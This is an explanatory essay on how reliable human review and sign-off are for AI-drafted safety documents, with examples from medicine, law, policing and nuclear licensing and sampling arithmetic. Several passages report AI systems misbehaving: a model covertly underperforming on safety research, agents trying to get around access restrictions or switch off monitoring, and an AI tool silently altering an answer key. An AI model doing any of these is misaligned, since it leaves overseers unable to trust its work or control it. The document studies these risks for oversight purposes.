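Reviewers can miss AI errors even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures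 were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made up the suggestions and set an error rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't predict how often errors get through in practice.

Language models have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians trained in using AI received diagnostic advice from a chatbot. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for those given only correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A polished account of how the agent reached its figure may therefore reassure the signer without making the figure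 safer to sign.

Human checking has worked better in medical dictation. *For the record* reviews research in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The task was easier, because many of these errors look odd on the page and a clinician who was in the room remembers what the patient said. Omissions were still hard to spot. This suggests that the people who check a safety summary should include someone who watched the tests.

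### Signed papers that contained AI errors

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings containing material invented by AI, usually nonexistent cases. It passed 500 entries in the autumn of 2025. By then he was adding two or three a day, up from about two a week before that spring. Many of the filings came from people without lawyers, and the database contains only errors somebody caught.

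The count shows that a signature under Rule 11 or a similar rule is not enough to make everyone look up a citation, which takes a few minutes and requires no judgement. It doesn't show how often signed filings contain such errors, because nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings that were fine. Most safety claims are far harder to check than a citation. Larkmoor's summary, unlike a court filing, also has no opponent who gains by finding a mistake.

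A British police chief lost his post after an AI error in a document that other people had prepared. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a November match at Aston Villa. The group relied on a West Midlands Police assessment that cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, because the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

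The AI error was only part of the reason, because an official inspection also found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that the force had looked for material to support a ban. But Guildford's position became much worse after he gave Parliament a wrong answer about how the force had produced the assessment. He had to answer because a chief constable is responsible for the force's work, whoever typed it. A record of which sentences came from Copilot would have let the force find the mistake and let Guildford answer correctly the first time.

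### Nuclear licensing

Reactor developers have to produce very long safety documents, and the US government is encouraging them to use AI. The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool called Gordian, made by the start-up Everstar, had produced a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in one day. A team of people would normally take four to six weeks. The tool took safety analyses that experts had written for a generic gas-cooled reactor and rearranged them into the form the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects.

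An expert reviewed the result. The announcement praises its "quality, rigor, and depth" but doesn't give the number of errors or how long the review took. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the reviewer called the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first complete draft. This is respectable for a day's work but well short of something an officer should sign.

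The reviewer also found that the tool had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a reactor normally runs at a pressure between 6 and 7 units and must never exceed 8. If a draft gives 7 as the safety limit, a checker who only confirms that the number appears in the cited document will miss that it is the top of the operating range.

Federal rules require the applicant or an authorised officer to sign a reactor application under oath or affirmation. A separate rule requires the information in it to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", with no exception for unnoticed errors. The officer who signs is therefore mainly at risk for deliberate falsehoods, while the company is also liable for mistakes. Nobody has had to swear to the Gordian chapter, a proof of concept for a reactor that no company has applied to build.

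The oath has never meant that the officer checked everything. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), an Idaho National Laboratory plan for testing AI drafting, reports that the NRC's review of an application from NuScale, a reactor developer, took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages. No officer could have read that much, so an officer who swears to such an application relies on the engineers who did the calculations and wrote the chapters. If AI writes the chapters, the officer needs some other reason to believe them.

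### What expert reviewers found in an AI-drafted safety analysis

Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues tested a different tool in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, published by Idaho National Laboratory in February 2026. They had a Microsoft drafting tool write the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a small test reactor, and nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the chapter. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, because the government's secure cloud did not allow newer models.

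Many of the errors were obvious to an expert. The draft gave a power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20. It described an emergency cooling system and boric acid controls that belong to other kinds of reactor. It also contained leftover instructions and bits of conversation between the AI agents. The analysts still estimated that the draft would cut the time needed to write the document by about half, but nobody finished the chapter and timed the work.

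Other errors were impossible to spot without the source. In one section, the Microsoft tool gave a leak limit for the containment building of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second instead of the 5,500 in the design document. The laboratory ran the same section through two newer chatbots. Both got this figure right, but one of them, ChatGPT using GPT-5.2, left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. An expert who read that section sentence by sentence could have found nothing false and still approved a description with a major part missing.

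The third system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the top score on every measure. Its description of the protection system specifies "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four channels can shut down the reactor, but then lists only three channels. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a provisional figure in the design documents or a fourth channel somewhere else. But an engineer would want to ask about it before signing, and the evaluation gave the passage full marks without comment. As models improve, the remaining errors are likely to be more like this one than the 600-megawatt reactor.

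The laboratory's plan was stricter than the test. It included comparison with an approved safety analysis written by people, reviewers who had not worked on that analysis, and a mock review by Energy Department staff. The test did not include the mock review, and there was no approved document in the same format for comparison because the test used a newer template.

### Whether reviewing is enough

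In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that all this rests on a misunderstanding of licensing, which is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a reactor's risks understand and control them. Engineers come to understand the plant partly by writing the documents, they say. They add that people tend to trust convincing text, and that checking it carefully enough to overcome this tendency could take longer than writing it. They also cite two NASA researchers, who found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments and warned that automating the work "might set the human up to fail".

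Some of their evidence is dated, including accuracy tests of models that developers have since replaced and a finding that AI made experienced programmers 19% slower in early 2025. The argument about understanding doesn't depend on accuracy, since a signer could approve a flawless draft and still not know how the plant might fail. The NRC can test a signer's understanding by asking questions that the signer must answer without the document. Larkmoor's state agency could do the same, and it would learn more from ten minutes of questions about how the agents counted attempts than from the signature.

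The Energy Department's next step is an AI agent that will check drafts against NRC guidance to confirm that they are ready to submit. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, from the newsletter fissionstack, says this arrangement is probably fine because the tools seem limited and a human expert validates the output. But it objects that no outsider can confirm those limits, and that nothing would alert a regulator if a later system had fewer of them.

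*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on scientific papers containing 145 planted errors. With ordinary instructions, both models found only a small fraction of the errors, and including the papers' figures made them worse. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the work roughly doubled the number they found. Both models are well behind today's best, so a current agent would probably do better. But anyone who relies on a reviewing agent should know how well it finds planted errors with the exact instructions it will use.

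### Four hundred claims and forty checks

A signer who can't check everything can check a sample. Suppose Larkmoor's quarterly summary and its annexes contain 400 factual claims, 8 of which are wrong. The researcher picks 40 at random and traces each to the raw logs. This takes ten hours at fifteen minutes a claim.

The researcher sees no error if all 8 wrong claims happen to be among the 360 left unchecked. The chance that the first wrong claim is among them is 360 in 400, the chance that the second is there too is 359 in 399, and so on for all eight:

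360/400 × 359/399 × … × 353/393 ≈ 0.43

So there is about a 43% chance that the sample is clean and the researcher signs a summary with eight errors in it. That assumes the researcher notices every error in the sample. If they notice only 70%, each wrong claim has a 7% chance of being both sampled and spotted, and the chance of finding no errors rises to about 56% (0.93⁸).

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If 27 of the 400 claims were wrong, a perfect checker would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding none in a sample of 40. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the original eight errors, a perfect checker would need to trace about 124 claims, which would take 31 hours. A checker who spots 70% of errors would need to trace almost 180. That is a reasonable amount of work for a company once a quarter, but not for one researcher on the day the draft arrives.

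A random sample of 40 contains, on average, 0.8 of the eight errors, so a researcher who corrects only the errors in the sample and then signs will usually leave seven or eight in place. A researcher who finds an error in the sample should look for its cause.

### Errors that a sample tends to miss

The calculation holds wherever the errors are, as long as the researcher picks claims at random. People seldom do this. They check the claims with tidy logs, or read one section closely and skim the rest. If the summary has ten sections of 40 claims and all eight errors are in one section, a researcher who reads one whole section has a 90% chance of missing every error, even though they checked the same number of claims.

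Errors with a common cause can be even harder to detect. If the agent that counted only successful attempts had also written the log summary that the researcher used for checking, the two would match however many entries the researcher sampled. A reviewing agent can also miss an error if it is built on the same model as the drafting agent and reads an ambiguous instruction the same way. A larger sample helps only if the checker compares it with evidence that the agent didn't produce.

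A sample also contains only claims that are in the document, so it would not have included the protection system that ChatGPT left out. To find omissions, someone has to write down beforehand what a complete summary should contain.

An agent's errors could also depend on the subject of the work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities research.

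Finally, every claim in a safety case can be true while the argument fails. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. One premise was that a model would need to be as good as the best humans at hiding its actions to cause such harm. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents that did great damage without anyone hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

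An accident doesn't prove that a model could do the same on purpose, but it shows that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through. A signer who traced every test score in Google DeepMind's paper would not have noticed the weak premise. The review took each of the six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. Larkmoor could not do that for every quarterly summary, but it could review the argument once a year and check the numbers each quarter.

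### What makes a signature informative

A regulator learns little from the statement "I have reviewed this summary". A signed list showing where each important claim came from and what somebody did to check it would be much more informative. Part of such a list for Larkmoor might look like this.

| Claim | Who or what produced it | What the checker did | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents tried to get around an access restriction 19 times | AI agent, from the access logs | Recounted from the raw logs with a separately written program | Engineer |
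| The model completed 13 of 30 hacking tasks | AI agent, from the test logs | Opened all 30 logs, including repeat runs | Safety researcher |
| No agent switched off its monitoring | Monitoring software, from two million transcripts | Read 200 transcripts chosen at random and found no case | Safety researcher |
| Risk from internal use remains low | AI draft, which staff rewrote | Judged the argument but did not test it | Chief technology officer |

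In the third row, finding no case in 200 random transcripts is good evidence that the rate is below about 1.5%, but 1.5% of two million is 30,000 transcripts. A reader who compares the claim with the check can see that the claim goes far beyond it. The officer could honestly sign a narrower statement that the software flagged no case and a random sample of 200 transcripts contained none.

Signing claim by claim takes more work, and staff can tick 400 boxes as carelessly as one. A company can measure how carefully they check by planting errors in a copy of the draft and counting how many the reviewers find, as the researchers did with the 145 errors in scientific papers. If reviewers catch seven out of ten, Larkmoor has a rough basis for the 70% in the sampling calculation, though with only ten errors the true rate could easily be 40% or 90%. Someone has to keep track of the planted errors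 so that none reaches the state agency.

The list depends on a provenance record. fissionstack predicts that an NRC reviewer will eventually ask which version of a model wrote a licence section, whether anyone has changed the tool's settings since, and whether someone can independently verify the reviewing agent's output. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for recording possible flaws in a safety case, and the form would answer some of these questions. It records who raised each doubt (a person or an automated tool), which version of the system the doubt applied to, and how the team dealt with it. It also keeps the doubts that the team rejected. A signer could read what worried the engineers and ask why they no longer considered it a problem. Gohar and colleagues have tried the form on only two systems, so it is promising but not yet an established practice.

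Records alone don't show that a figure is right, because an agent can keep perfect notes of a wrong count. For the most important claims, somebody should reproduce the result by a different method. The engineer in the first row of the table starts from the raw logs and a written definition of an attempt, without looking at the agent's program. If the engineer gets 19 and the agent gets 4, the disagreement reveals the error in the counting rule, and the engineer can correct every figure that depends on it at once. One re-run can therefore remove eight errors that a sample of 40 would probably have left in place.

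The re-run can use AI, as long as a person checks it too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of mistakes by language models, reports that the AI tools its own researchers used for coding and analysis invented a summary of a code review, made up a quotation and silently altered an answer key. Manual checks caught all three errors before publication, and the study recommends setting aside time for such checks and reporting what they find. The altered answer key is the most worrying, because it changed the standard that a re-run would use. Larkmoor should therefore store its definitions and raw logs where the agents can read them but not edit them.

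Some tests are too expensive to repeat every quarter, and a few may be impossible to repeat once the company has retired the model. In those cases, the officer can sign the claims that somebody has reproduced and mark the rest as the agent's unverified results.
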